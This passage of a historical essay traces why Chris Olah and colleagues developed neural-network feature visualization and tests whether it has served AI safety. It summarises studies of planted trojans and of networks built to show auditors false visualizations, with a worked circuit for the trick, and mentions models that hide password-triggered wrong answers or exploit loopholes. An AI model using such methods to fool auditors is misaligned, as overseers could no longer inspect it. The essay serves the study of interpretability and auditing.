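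The same people wrote about the same work in the journal and on the company's blog on the same day. They gave safety as one of their reasons in the journal but didn't mention it on the blog, so leaving a reason out of a blog post is weak evidence that they didn't have it in mind. The post is much shorter, so they had to cut something, but they chose to keep the puzzle and the pictures rather than safety.

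### Activation atlases, 2019

A year later the group published an activation atlas, a map of what one layer of a network can represent. They collected activations from a million photographs, placed similar activations close together, and used feature visualization to draw a picture for each area of the map.

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) began with the scientific question of what neural networks have learned that lets them classify images so well. In the conclusion, Carter and colleagues added more practical and creative aims. Looking inside a network could build confidence in it and reveal "places where it isn't doing what we want". It could also help people design networks, which they thought was done almost blindly when the only guide was whether an error rate rose or fell. They also imagined artists using an atlas as a palette,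 dipping a brush into "tree" instead of green. They gave these creative uses several paragraphs but didn't name safety.

Two companies announced the article. Shan Carter, its first author, was then at Google. In his announcement of 6 March, posted under the article's title, he described how a network works as "a bit of a mystery" (Carter, 2019). He mentioned self-driving systems as one use of such networks and reported that the atlases can expose misunderstandings in a model. He hoped they would help make machine learning "more accessible and interpretable". Carter did not make a safety argument, although these points gave him enough material for one.

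Olah and Schubert wrote *Introducing activation atlases* for OpenAI, their new employer. They wrote that understanding neural networks "isn't solely a question of scientific curiosity". Programmers can review the code of critical ordinary software before anyone uses it, but they could do much less of this review with a neural network. Olah and Schubert argued that this lack of understanding makes it harder to audit networks and, where the stakes are high, to ensure that they are safe. They called the collaboration with Google "safety-relevant research".

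Both announcements describe the same experiments, so the difference between them must come from the writers or their employers. These two influences are hard to separate because no one wrote for both companies. OpenAI's post also ends by inviting readers to apply for a job there, so Olah and Schubert were partly writing for people who might want to do this kind of work.

### The natural science of 2020

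The next article, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), presented its research as a natural science. All six authors, including Carter, were at OpenAI by March 2020, so if working there had made the group describe its research as safety work, the effect should have been strongest in this article.

Olah and colleagues compared feature visualization to the microscope, which let people see cells and led to a new branch of biology. They proposed to study individual neurons and the connections between them just as patiently, and they modelled their three main claims on a nineteenth-century statement of cell theory. In a section titled "Interpretability as a Natural Science", they observed that people often judge interpretability methods by whether the methods are useful "rather than whether we're learning true statements". They wanted researchers to make claims about networks that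 an experiment could disprove.

In Stokes's terms, they presented themselves as Bohr rather than Pasteur. They came closest to a practical purpose when they said that researchers would have to concentrate on "a handful of models of particular societal importance" if different networks turned out to have little in common. They did not state safety as an aim, even though they thanked Amodei, Dewey, Steinhardt and other people who worked on it.

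The same team made another analogy to biology when it released Microscope, an online collection of visualizations. OpenAI compared the tool's nine vision models to the "model organisms" that biologists study in detail.

| Date | Text | Venue | Reasons given | Safety named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | *Feature Visualization* | Distill | A growing sense that people need to understand networks | No |
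| November 2017 | *Feature Visualization* (announcement) | Google | Curiosity; helping other researchers use the techniques | No |
| March 2018 | *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* | Distill | Confidence in behaviour; bias; curiosity; human oversight | Yes |
| March 2018 | Google's announcement | Google | Finding out how networks do what they do | No |
| March 2019 | *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* | Distill | What networks have learned; confidence; better research; creative tools | No |
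| March 2019 | Carter's announcement | Google | Curiosity; making machine learning accessible and interpretable | No |
| March 2019 | OpenAI's announcement | OpenAI | Auditing; finding weaknesses; safety | Yes |
| March 2020 | Olah and colleagues | Distill | Building a natural science of neural networks | No |

### Who founded Distill, and who paid for its prize

All four articles appeared in Distill, so we would read them differently if the journal had a hidden safety purpose, but its founders stated a different one. Y Combinator's *Distill* names Olah and Carter as the founding editors and the main people behind the idea. Carter and Olah (2017) announced the launch in *Distill* on 20 March, arguing that science is about human understanding as well as new results. Researchers who made good explanations or interactive diagrams got little academic credit, partly because ordinary journals could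 not publish them.

OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research, a research organisation connected with the start-up investor Y Combinator, supported the journal's launch. OpenAI and DeepMind gave reasons similar to the founders'. OpenAI's *Distill* (Brockman and Karpathy, 2017) said the journal would make machine learning easier to explain, and DeepMind's *Distill* praised clear communication because it lets researchers build on each other's findings. Carter and Olah described the journal as independent, and when the editors announced a pause in publication, they wrote that volunteers ran it (Distill, 2021).

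The money from a safety programme went to a prize for clear explanations, which the founders launched alongside the journal. According to Distill, the prize began with $125,000 from Olah, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google's Jeff Dean, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker. Each winner was to receive about $10,000. The prize was legally separate from the journal, and its judges were not supposed to favour work published there.

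Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* records a grant of $25,000, a fifth of the total, in March 2017. Open Philanthropy made it under its programme on "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", and Dewey was the grant investigator. It gave three possible benefits:

- A culture of fully understanding machine learning systems might make undesirable side effects less likely.
- Open Philanthropy might get to know researchers who think clearly, and who might then think clearly about risks from advanced AI.
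- Clearer explanations might make machine learning more interpretable over time, which could reduce those risks.

Open Philanthropy added that the third benefit was "not a major consideration" in the decision. A funder concerned with AI risk had therefore seen the connection between interpretability and safety eight months before the 2017 article, but gave it little weight. Open Philanthropy also estimated a 60% chance that the prize would have run just as well without its money, and only a 10% chance that the prize would not have gone ahead.

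Distill's staff reviewed this description of the grant before Open Philanthropy published it, so at least one person at the journal knew the argument. But the grant does not make the journal's articles safety research, because it paid for none of them and the prize rewarded only clear explanation.

Distill gave priority to questions in the "science of deep learning", according to a blog post about a later article, *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (2020). Olah's reason was that "there is so much more to a neural network than its test loss", the measure of its errors on new data.

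Distill was also an easy place for Olah to state whatever reasons he liked. He was one of its editors, though the journal assigned his articles to independent acting editors, its way of handling conflicts of interest in a small field where many people knew each other (Distill, 2018). Reviewers might still have objected to a passage about AI risk, but the 2018 article passed review with one.

### Olah's move to OpenAI

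Olah writes on his website that he worked at Google Brain, then led interpretability research at OpenAI, and later helped found Anthropic, which he describes as an AI company focused on the safety of large models. He gives no dates there, but he signed the March 2018 announcement as a Google researcher and the March 2019 one for OpenAI. His group at OpenAI was the Clarity team.

Olah named safety as a purpose of visualization while he was still at Google, so his later move to OpenAI can't have caused this, though the same interest may have led to both. Changing employers is stronger evidence of motive than a sentence in an article, because it is a bigger commitment. But the move also fits other motives. OpenAI let Olah lead a team that spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of mostly one image classifier, and a researcher driven by pure curiosity would have wanted that too.

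### Why did the stated reasons change?

A simple change in the group's aims doesn't explain, at least in Olah's case, why some of the publications mention safety and others don't. He was already interested in safety by June 2016, well before the November 2017 article left it out and the March 2018 article included it. If his aims explained the difference, he would also have had to lose that interest for the atlas article and regain it for OpenAI's announcement of the same article.

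A narrower version is more plausible, in which Olah cared about safety for some time before he had a good argument that pictures of neurons could help with it. The 2016 paper contains no such argument, and the one in the 2018 article depends on a training method from 2017.

Another possible explanation is that the audience changed. This fits the announcements well, because Olah wrote about curiosity for Google's readers in 2018 and about auditing for OpenAI's in 2019. It explains the articles less well, since all four appeared in the same journal and only one names safety. The articles' subjects probably matter more. The 2017 article is about how to make the pictures, while the 2018 article is about what people could do with them, so it is a more natural place to discuss why anyone would need to.

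Olah may still have had a safety aim all along and mentioned it once it became respectable. There is slight evidence of an early connection. Open Philanthropy (2015) lists a conversation with Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt on 21 March 2015, three months before the DeepDream post, as part of an investigation of machine learning. Amodei was already one of Open Philanthropy's scientific advisers. They discussed topics including future applications and important research goals that other funders neglected, but the published summary doesn't mention safety. When Amodei and colleagues published their safety paper the next year, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy described four of the six as "friends and technical advisors", without naming them.

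So before he worked on the DeepDream post, Olah already knew people who would soon write about AI safety. That makes an early safety motive somewhat more likely, but people talk to funders for many reasons, and this conversation was about machine learning in general.

Respectability is also a weak explanation for why safety went unmentioned in 2017. Olah had already written about AI safety under his own name in June 2016, on the blog of his employer, Google. And in 2020 the group seems to have worried about being respected as scientists. Olah and colleagues sensed "some anxiety in the interpretability community that we aren't taken very seriously", because others found the research too qualitative and not scientific enough. An appeal to safety wouldn't have answered that complaint, but a comparison with the discovery of cells might have.

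The later texts also help in judging the earlier ones, because they show how often Olah mentioned safety when he is known to have cared about it. He was an author of seven of the eight texts in the table, assuming that he helped to write the unsigned announcement of 2017, and two of the seven name safety. At that rate, he would leave it out five times in seven even with the interest. Suppose there was an even chance that he had a safety motive in 2015, and that without one he would never have mentioned safety. The silence of the DeepDream post then gives

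odds of a motive = 1 × (5/7) / 1 = 5/7

which is a probability of about 42%, down from 50%. Seven texts are a small sample, most of them had several authors, and caring about safety is not the same as doing this particular research for its sake. But the DeepDream post appeared on a Google blog, and Olah's two later announcements of visualization research for Google left safety out as well, so its silence probably counts for even less than the calculation suggests.

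## What have the researchers said since about their motives?

In 2021 Olah said that curiosity had drawn him to neural networks, and he named safety as one of his reasons for still studying them. When he told the story of DeepDream, he talked about excitement and mystery and did not mention safety. In his 2025 history of the field, Amodei presents the early research alongside warnings about powerful AI but doesn't say why anyone began it. Both men worked at an AI safety company when they gave these accounts and had some incentive to say that safety had motivated the research from the start, so the fact that neither said this is some evidence that it hadn't.

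### What Hubinger reported in 2019

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) is the fullest early account of how Olah thought his research could help with safety. Evan Hubinger wrote it to explain Olah's thinking to others who worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Olah, who led the Clarity team at OpenAI at the time, discussed the post with him at length. Olah listed four ways interpretability could help, and Hubinger kept them in Olah's order of importance.

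Auditing came first. Developers would inspect what a model had learned before anyone used it, and if they found something dangerous they would discard it and train another. The Clarity team measured progress with a game. One researcher secretly changes a network, for instance so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher has to identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. In 2015 Mordvintsev and colleagues had asked how to check that a network had learned the right features, but they did not test whether their pictures could show this. The game is such a test, so it comes much closer to being designed as safety research. Hubinger added that auditing depends on the model not actively deceiving the tools.

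Next was deliberate design, in which researchers would improve models by understanding them instead of by trial and error, and would then know better how the models might fail. Olah compared the field to people who build bridges by piling up wood and may not notice that they lack engineering analysis, because they have never seen it done. Zeiler and Fergus had complained about trial and error in 2013, but they wanted more accurate models. For someone worried about powerful AI, better models bring harm as well as benefits. According to Hubinger, Olah accepted this and was willing to bet that the benefits would outweigh the harm.

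The third way, which Olah and Satyanarayan had proposed in 2018, was feedback on how a model reaches its decisions. Hubinger quotes their argument, but he quotes no published safety argument for the other three ways.

The last idea was to use models as microscopes. People would train a model to predict data, look inside it to see what it had learned, and act on that knowledge themselves, so they would not need to build an agent, a system that acts in the world on its own. Olah's example was Google Translate. It gives people translations, but a microscope version would give them all the knowledge of language that the program has absorbed. He thought agents would probably outcompete such systems, so he was mostly relying on the other three ideas.

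For the microscope idea, Hubinger quoted *Visualizing Representations*, Olah's essay of January 2015. Olah compared a neural network to a telescope. People can learn about the telescope from how it magnifies the sky, but what they learn about the stars is more remarkable. So the core of the idea was in print five months before DeepDream. But the quoted passage is about learning from data, and it doesn't mention agents or any danger that using networks this way would avoid. The idea was four years old when Hubinger wrote, but the safety reason for it was apparently new in print.

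By 2019 Olah also had a reason to expect methods developed on image classifiers to work on far more capable systems. He thought weak networks are hard to understand because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and rely on confused ones instead. He had found InceptionV1, a Google classifier, easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. He expected models to keep getting easier to interpret until they reached roughly human level, and then to get harder as they began to use concepts that people don't share. This extrapolation is bold, but it connects pictures of neurons to the safety of future AI, which neither the DeepDream post nor the 2016 safety paper had done.

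Hubinger warned that the post was "my interpretation of what Chris believes, not necessarily what he actually believes". He also wrote that Olah's thoughts on the subject "haven't really been recorded previously". This slightly understates the record, since Hubinger quotes a passage from 2018, but it is otherwise consistent with Olah not having written an early safety argument for feature visualization. If he had, he could have pointed Hubinger to it during their discussions. The post is good evidence of what Olah thought in 2019, but it doesn't establish what he thought in 2015, because Hubinger doesn't say when Olah formed these views.

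*Zoom In*, which Olah and colleagues published in March 2020, does not discuss safety, but Olah had already given Hubinger four safety arguments for that kind of research.

### How Olah says he began

In 2021, 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do a lot of good, published two long interviews with Olah, both conducted by Rob Wiblin. The one about Olah's life is *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*.

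In 2012 Olah won a Thiel Fellowship, which gave him $100,000 to work on whatever he liked for two years. He started with 3D printers, hoping that free design software would help bring them to everyone and perhaps end scarcity. In 2012 or 2013 he had dinner with Amodei, then a graduate student, and Holden Karnofsky, who told him that the plan didn't seem valuable but would teach him useful skills. About a year into the fellowship, Olah switched to machine learning. He said the dinner had contributed a little, and that his main collaborator on the printers had also dropped out. Olah first learned about neural networks at seminars in Toronto, which Michael Nielsen was running as practice for a textbook he was writing on them.

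Wiblin asked Olah whether Karnofsky had recommended machine learning. "No, not at all," said Olah, who was already excited about it for other reasons. Neural networks could do things that no one knew how to program, and no one knew what was going on inside them. That question "just really hooked me", he said.

This recollection deserves more trust than most because Olah passed up an easy chance to say that a thoughtful philanthropist had sent him into AI for the good of the world. Wiblin's question invited that answer, and Olah was helping to start a company focused on AI safety and talking to an audience that cared about the subject. His answer also agrees with his January 2015 essay.

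Olah's conversation with Open Philanthropy in March 2015 seemed to be slight evidence of an early interest in safety, and the dinner makes it weaker still. He had met Amodei and Karnofsky before he switched to machine learning, so the fact that he knew them does little to suggest that a shared concern about AI had brought them together.

Olah wanted to do good before he studied neural networks, as his hopes for the printers show. He also told 80,000 Hours that at Google Brain he tried to have a few conversations about effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others, and that his colleagues seemed confused by him. Some people in that movement worried about AI risk, so Olah may have had a safety motive that he didn't share with colleagues because they wouldn't have understood it. But he doesn't say that he raised AI risk in those conversations.

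Olah's account of DeepDream is about discovery. Mordvintsev found the first results and gave a talk about them, and Olah dropped his other projects to join in. Olah spent hours trying different layers and varying the method. One finding was that the network responded to arms attached to barbells. This is the part of the 2015 post that comes closest to safety, but he remembered it as part of a moment of "really intense mystery". He was a little sad that they got so much attention before they understood what they had found. He compared DeepDream to a distorted piece of glass that somebody notices makes things look larger, and feature visualization to the proper lens that came later.

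Olah had much more reason to mention safety to this audience than to the readers of Google's blog in 2015, so leaving it out is better evidence here. On the other hand, Wiblin had asked for the highlights of his time at Google, not for his reasons. Suppose that someone with a safety motive would have mentioned it at this point 60% of the time, and that someone without one would have claimed it 10% of the time. Both numbers are guesses. The silence of the DeepDream post had left the odds of a safety motive at 5/7, and they now become

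odds of a motive = 5/7 × 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.32

which is a probability of about 24%, down from 42%.

Olah's explanation for leaving Google is not about safety either. He told 80,000 Hours that after a few years he had a strong and unusual vision of how to do interpretability research, and that he wanted to build a group around it and share results as they came. He and his managers agreed that Google probably wasn't the best place for this. One would expect this explanation from a researcher driven by curiosity, though it doesn't show why he chose OpenAI.

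The interview is also a check on Hubinger's account, which presented Distill as part of Olah's plan to get machine learning researchers to work on understanding their models, which would help with safety. In 2021 Olah gave only the purpose he and Carter had announced in 2017, to win academic credit for good explanations. The two purposes are compatible, but only Hubinger connected Distill to safety.

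### What Olah said about safety in 2021

Near the start of the interview about his life, Olah said of the question of how networks work, "I care about that for safety reasons". He added that he also just wanted to understand something so strange. He was describing his reasons as of 2021, and when he tells the story of how he began, he mentions only the wish to understand.

Olah explained the safety reason in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. Developers can test a system only for the failures they expect, but looking inside it might reveal problems that nobody thought of. His example was CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. He and his colleagues found neurons in it for almost every trait that American law protects from discrimination, including pregnancy. Researchers who worried only about race and gender would not have thought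 to check whether a model could discriminate against parents.

Olah called this concern "a big part of my motivation" for studying networks, then added, "or how I think studying these systems can make things more safe". These claims differ, because someone can see a safety benefit in research he would do anyway.

Later in the same interview, Wiblin asked whether interpretability had made any system work better. Olah didn't know of a compelling example, and he said that in some ways he liked that his research had generally not made models more capable. In this context he described his research as "quite purely safety oriented", and he seems to have meant its effects rather than his reasons for doing it. As a statement about motive, the phrase would conflict with most of what he had published and with what he told Wiblin about curiosity. Quoting it alone could make feature visualization sound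 like a safety project from the beginning.

Wiblin had opened with a similar suggestion, that Olah seemed to have spent the last eight years, which would go back to 2013, helping to solve the AI alignment problem. Olah answered that he didn't have a very confident view of what the safety problem was, and neither accepted nor corrected Wiblin's description. He said he had worked on interpretability for about seven years, on and off.

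Olah also said he could imagine a future in which AI was safe and people were happy but no longer understood the world around them. He found this sad, and part of his motivation was to make a different future possible. This motive is distinct from both curiosity and preventing harm. Hubinger had presented microscopes as a way to avoid dangerous agents, but in 2021 Olah emphasised that he found the idea "really beautiful".

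Another of Olah's remarks may explain why *Zoom In* presented interpretability as a natural science. Years earlier, a colleague he respected had told him that all interpretability research was "bullshit". Olah said that if people can't understand networks, interpretability makes no sense as an approach to safety, so he wanted to establish a few small claims that were objectively correct. On this account, patiently studying single neurons served safety indirectly. That is plausible, but in 2020 Olah and his colleagues did not connect their worry about being taken seriously with safety, so for that article the safety justification came later.

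Still, his concern for safety was sincere by 2021. He told 80,000 Hours that he was deeply upset about factory farming and global poverty, and that in some ways he wished he could work on those instead of AI, if he thought that was the best thing for him to do. He would have had no reason to say this if he had stayed in AI only because he enjoyed the puzzles.

But when he explained how he chose research problems, he compared researchers to investors looking for ideas that others undervalue. Some find them because they care about things most people don't, such as safety or animal welfare, and others because they have an insight most people lack. He thought a lot of his own research came from an insight rather than from his values, because he believed that with enough effort people could genuinely understand neural networks and few others were betting on it.

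Olah also had practical reasons to sound concerned about safety. Anthropic had 17 staff, and he used the interview to recruit engineers and a security specialist. He told listeners that an engineer who made the company's computers 10% more reliable would in effect be giving millions of dollars to an organisation focused on the safety of large models. He also hoped that safe and reliable systems would be worth money. His account of being motivated by curiosity is therefore more trustworthy than his account of being motivated by safety.

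### Amodei's history of the field

Amodei, who runs Anthropic and co-founded it with Olah and others, published his history of the research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). The essay starts with the dangers of AI that nobody understands. Such systems might deceive people or seek power, for example, or users might trick them into helping to make weapons. Amodei concludes that working out how models operate seems overwhelmingly important, and then tells the history. He doesn't claim that these dangers are why the research began, though a reader could easily assume so. In the main text he says only that Olah was one of the first to try to understand all the pieces of a network systematically, at Google and then at OpenAI.

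Amodei dates the early era from 2014 to 2020. He says its main results were the discovery of neurons that detect things like cars and wheels, and of the connections between them, such as the ones that make a car detector respond to wheels below the car. His dates fit Olah's career better than they fit feature visualization, which began in 2009. Amodei is writing about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a network's mechanism from its parts, so he can reasonably leave out the earlier university groups. But those groups include the researchers whose stated reasons had the least to do with AI safety.

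Amodei warned that his views were "inevitably colored" by what he had seen at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. That experience could also have made him a good witness, since he had known Olah since 2012 or 2013. In an August 2016 interview with Conn, however, he mentioned Olah's visualization work without connecting it to their safety agenda.

Olah and Satyanarayan compared their diagrams to an MRI scan in 2018 without mentioning safety. In 2025 Amodei hoped for an "MRI for AI" that could find a model's tendency to lie or seek power so that developers could correct it.

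He also had a commercial reason to present interpretability as urgent. Anthropic planned to use it to "create a unique advantage" over competitors, especially in industries that need explanations for decisions. Olah commented on drafts of the essay, so it is not independent evidence for his own statements.

Two remarks in Amodei's essay are the most useful for judging the early work, and neither depends on the history the essay tells. He admitted that the progress so far was scientifically impressive but did not directly show how to reduce the risks he had listed, and he had little to gain from saying so. He also told academics that interpretability "has the flavor of basic science", but this is weaker evidence because he was trying to persuade them to join the field. The scientists Calvert interviewed similarly chose the word "basic" to suit their listeners.

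In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from 2024, Fridman introduces Olah as a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability and calls the field a very promising approach to keeping superintelligent AI safe. His description is evidence of how an interviewer understood the field in 2024, but not of why Olah entered it.

The main claims compare with the texts of the time as follows:

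| Later account | Texts of the time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Olah: curiosity drew him to neural networks | In January 2015 he gave understanding them as his "real goal" | Agreement |
| Olah: DeepDream was a moment of excitement and mystery | The 2015 post expresses surprise, asks how networks work and doesn't mention safety | Agreement |
| Hubinger: feedback on a model's reasoning can make it safer | The 2018 article makes the same argument | Agreement |
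| Hubinger: models used as microscopes would be safer than agents | The passage from January 2015 contains the idea but not the safety reason | No evidence for the safety reason |
| Olah: rigorous claims about neurons would support interpretability as an approach to safety | The 2020 article mentions the need for rigour but not the safety aim | No evidence for the safety aim |
| Olah: his research was "quite purely safety oriented" | Most of his articles give other reasons | Conflict, if he meant his motives |

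### Mordvintsev and Tyka

Mordvintsev and Tyka, who signed the DeepDream post with Olah, did not necessarily share his motives. Mordvintsev went on to study self-organizing systems, in which many simple parts follow local rules and together form a pattern. Tyka continued to make art and to work on mapping brains. Their later work is weak evidence of their motives in 2015, since people's interests change, but it doesn't suggest that either man had wanted to make AI safe. Mordvintsev's own recollection that he was trying to sharpen a picture doesn't suggest it either.

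Mordvintsev says he already had the first DeepDream results when Olah joined. If Olah was thinking about safety by then, that could have influenced the experiments he ran over the next few weeks and his part in the post, but not the invention of the technique.

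## Has feature visualization served safety, and does that settle what it was?

Researchers' reasons for making pictures of neurons don't show whether the pictures made any system safer. Since 2020, several groups have investigated this by giving people the pictures and a task with a known answer. The pictures contain information about a network, but ordinary photographs are often at least as informative, and an auditor who relied on the pictures could easily miss a fault. The ideas Olah and his colleagues developed while studying the pictures have probably influenced safety research more than the pictures themselves.

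### Predicting what a unit responds to

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1. Participants saw example images that activated a channel strongly and others that activated it very little, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The example images were synthesized in some trials and, as a simple baseline, photographs in others.

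People did better with the photographs, and their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster on average. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference, and using channels picked for being easy to interpret didn't help much. The first experiment had only ten participants, but a second with 23 gave the same result.

Photographs might simply be better for recognizing other photographs, though. The main argument for synthesized images was that they show what causes an activation, for instance whether a channel responds to a bird or to the branch it sits on. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 323 crowdworkers. They saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered by a square, and were asked which copy activated the channel more. Someone who had learned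 from the example images that the channel detects birds would choose the copy with the bird still visible.

| Example images shown | Correct choice of photograph (Borowski and colleagues) | Correct choice of covered copy (Zimmermann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |
| Synthesized | 82% | 68% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

Guessing would score 50% in both tests. In the second, synthesized images were slightly more helpful than no images, but not significantly more helpful than photographs. The margins of error were about three or four points, so synthesized images may have a small advantage over photographs, but the test gives no sign of a large one.

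Tests like the first may also make people seem better at telling what a unit detects than they are. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated a later version of the test but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which show almost nothing about what the unit detects. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on another. They could apparently rule out the wrong photograph without knowing what the unit detected. Scores from such tests are therefore hard to compare between networks. Comparing synthesized images with photographs on the same network is less of a problem, because both groups could use the same shortcut.

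Colin and colleagues replaced the two-way choice with a task in which people click where a feature should appear in a new photograph. Each participant saw a synthesized image, nine photographs and heatmaps showing where the feature was active in those photographs, so the test doesn't show how much the synthesized image contributed. On a scale where chance is 50 and the best possible click is 100, participants' clicks scored 86 for an ordinary classifier and between 71 and 80 for four newer general-purpose vision models of about the same size. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the model with the lowest score.

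These results don't support Olah's expectation, reported in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, that models would become easier to interpret until they reached roughly human level. Colin and colleagues found no correlation between how well a model performed and how interpretable its features were. They compared only six models and the final layer of each, so the result is far from conclusive. But it does make Olah's reason for applying lessons from image classifiers to more capable systems look weaker.

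The pictures have also improved since 2017. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which tested 174 people on the covered-photograph task, the choice of visualization method significantly affected how often they answered correctly. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found in *VITAL* that a standard classifier recognized the intended class in 21% of the pictures produced by the 2017 method and 99.9% of those produced by their own. The 58 people in their study also found the new pictures easier to understand.

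However, Görgün and colleagues get clearer pictures by making the activations inside the network resemble those that real photographs produce. The program therefore depends on a collection of photographs again, which synthesizing images was partly meant to avoid. Hand-designed penalties have a related problem because they may introduce biases from outside the network, according to *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

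### Finding planted faults

Finding a dangerous fault takes more than predicting an activation. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a classifier and measured whether pictures helped people find them. A trojan is a hidden association between a trigger and a wrong answer. One made the network tend to label photographs containing a fork as cicadas. Other triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face, or visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin.

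To plant the fork trojan, Casper and colleagues relabelled some training photographs that already contained forks. For the patch and style trojans, they altered one in every 3,000 training images. They then used nine methods to draw what might trigger each wrong answer. They showed people the ten best pictures and asked them to choose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. They surveyed 1,000 people, 100 for each method and 100 who saw the pictures from all nine.

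Four of the methods were versions of feature visualization. The two that built pictures from waves, as the 2017 method does, were unsuccessful. Another version used a small network to generate the picture, much as Nguyen and colleagues had done for the regular patterns that fooled AlexNet. It was among the best methods for visualizing the output neuron for the wrong class, but did worse on neurons inside the network.

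That difference matters because Olah's group had worked mostly on neurons inside the network. Casper and colleagues thought several neurons probably recognize a trigger together, so pictures of single neurons show only parts of it along with distracting details. No single method helped people identify the trigger more than half the time, and none worked in general for visual styles.

A real audit would probably be harder, because networks learn trojans unusually strongly and auditors don't get a list of eight possible answers. But Casper and colleagues warned that a poor result on 12 trojans doesn't prove a tool worthless. They also tested 16 methods that mark the important parts of an existing image. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector at locating the trigger, even in images that contained it. Drawing the trigger from scratch is a harder task, so the better visualization methods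 did fairly well by comparison.

### Pictures that mislead

An auditor also has to worry about someone who wants the audit to fail. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks that behave normally on photographs but give false pictures under feature visualization. Their method works because synthesized images look different from photographs at every step of the optimization, so a small classifier can tell them apart.

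Suppose an auditor wants to know what the "feather" unit detects. Let F be the activation of the real feather unit, D that of a donut unit, and E the output of the small classifier, which is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesized image. The circuit can be written as three new units, where k is a large number:

B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

The auditor inspects A. With k = 100, a photograph with F = 8 and D = 3 gives B = 0 and C = 8, so A behaves exactly like the feather unit. A synthesized image with the same F and D gives B = 3 and C = 0, so A follows the donut unit, and activation maximization therefore produces an image of a donut.

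Geirhos and colleagues did this for every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 and could make the pictures show whatever they liked, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different trick, they made all 512 units in one layer of another network produce nearly identical pictures without changing its accuracy.

They also found a problem in a network that nobody had tampered with. They compared each layer's activations for synthesized pictures of a class with its activations for photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a synthesized cat were no more similar to those for photographs of cats than to those for photographs of other things. The similarity rose only in the last third. A synthesized picture can therefore strongly activate the right unit without the network processing it as it would a photograph.

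There is also a mathematical reason for caution, since knowing where a function peaks doesn't determine its other values. Two units could both reach their maximum of 1 on the same picture and their minimum of 0 on another, yet for a photograph of a dog, one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing the two extremes can't guarantee a better prediction of a unit's response to other images than always guessing the halfway point.

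This proof covers the worst case, and trained networks are not arbitrary functions. People in the 2020 experiment predicted activations from synthesized images well above chance. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend the pictures for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it, and they advise regulators not to rely on them when auditing a network that someone else trained. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), which applies the technique to a model of brain responses, gives a similar warning. For a brain region that responds to faces, the picture with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like.

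### From pictures to language models

The ideas behind this research have been used more widely than the pictures themselves. According to Amodei, he and his colleagues at Anthropic began looking in language models in 2021 for single neurons with a clear meaning, like those in image classifiers. They found some, but most neurons responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. Olah and colleagues had already seen a simple example of such a mixture in the neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

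Researchers call the cause superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. To separate the concepts, Anthropic used sparse autoencoders, which learn to describe each set of activations as a combination of a few items, called features, from a much longer list. Amodei reports more than 30 million features in one model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

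The researchers then traced how features affect one another, as Olah's group had done with car and wheel detectors. When someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a "Dallas" feature helps activate a "Texas" feature, which leads to "Austin". Research on language models thus continued the earlier search for meaningful parts and the connections between them.

The image technique was harder to transfer because it changes pixels in small steps, and there is no text partway between one word and another. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains that researchers therefore usually run a large collection of text through a language model and keep the passages that activate a feature most. Researchers had used the same approach with photographs, and feature visualization was supposed to improve on it.

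*Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) describes a way to synthesize text instead. The program maximizes a(t) − λR(t), as for images, but t is a prompt and R(t) measures how unlikely the text is under the language model. The program uses the gradient to select promising swaps of words or parts of words, tries a number of them and keeps the best. Cardoso and colleagues developed a more effective search and tested it on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, but in 2026 they still called the approach "underexplored" for language models.

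Some research in this branch has a safety task built in. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) cites the DeepDream post and the 2017 article as inspiration for finding text that triggers hidden behaviour, such as deliberately wrong answers after a password. It judges that existing methods did not yet give enough fluency and control for practical safety use.

Anthropic has also tested its interpretability tools in an exercise that Amodei described in 2025. One team deliberately gave a model a problem, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. This is much closer to a safety test than anything in the DeepDream post. But Amodei doesn't say how the teams would have done without those tools, and the exercise was practice rather than a check on a model about to be released.

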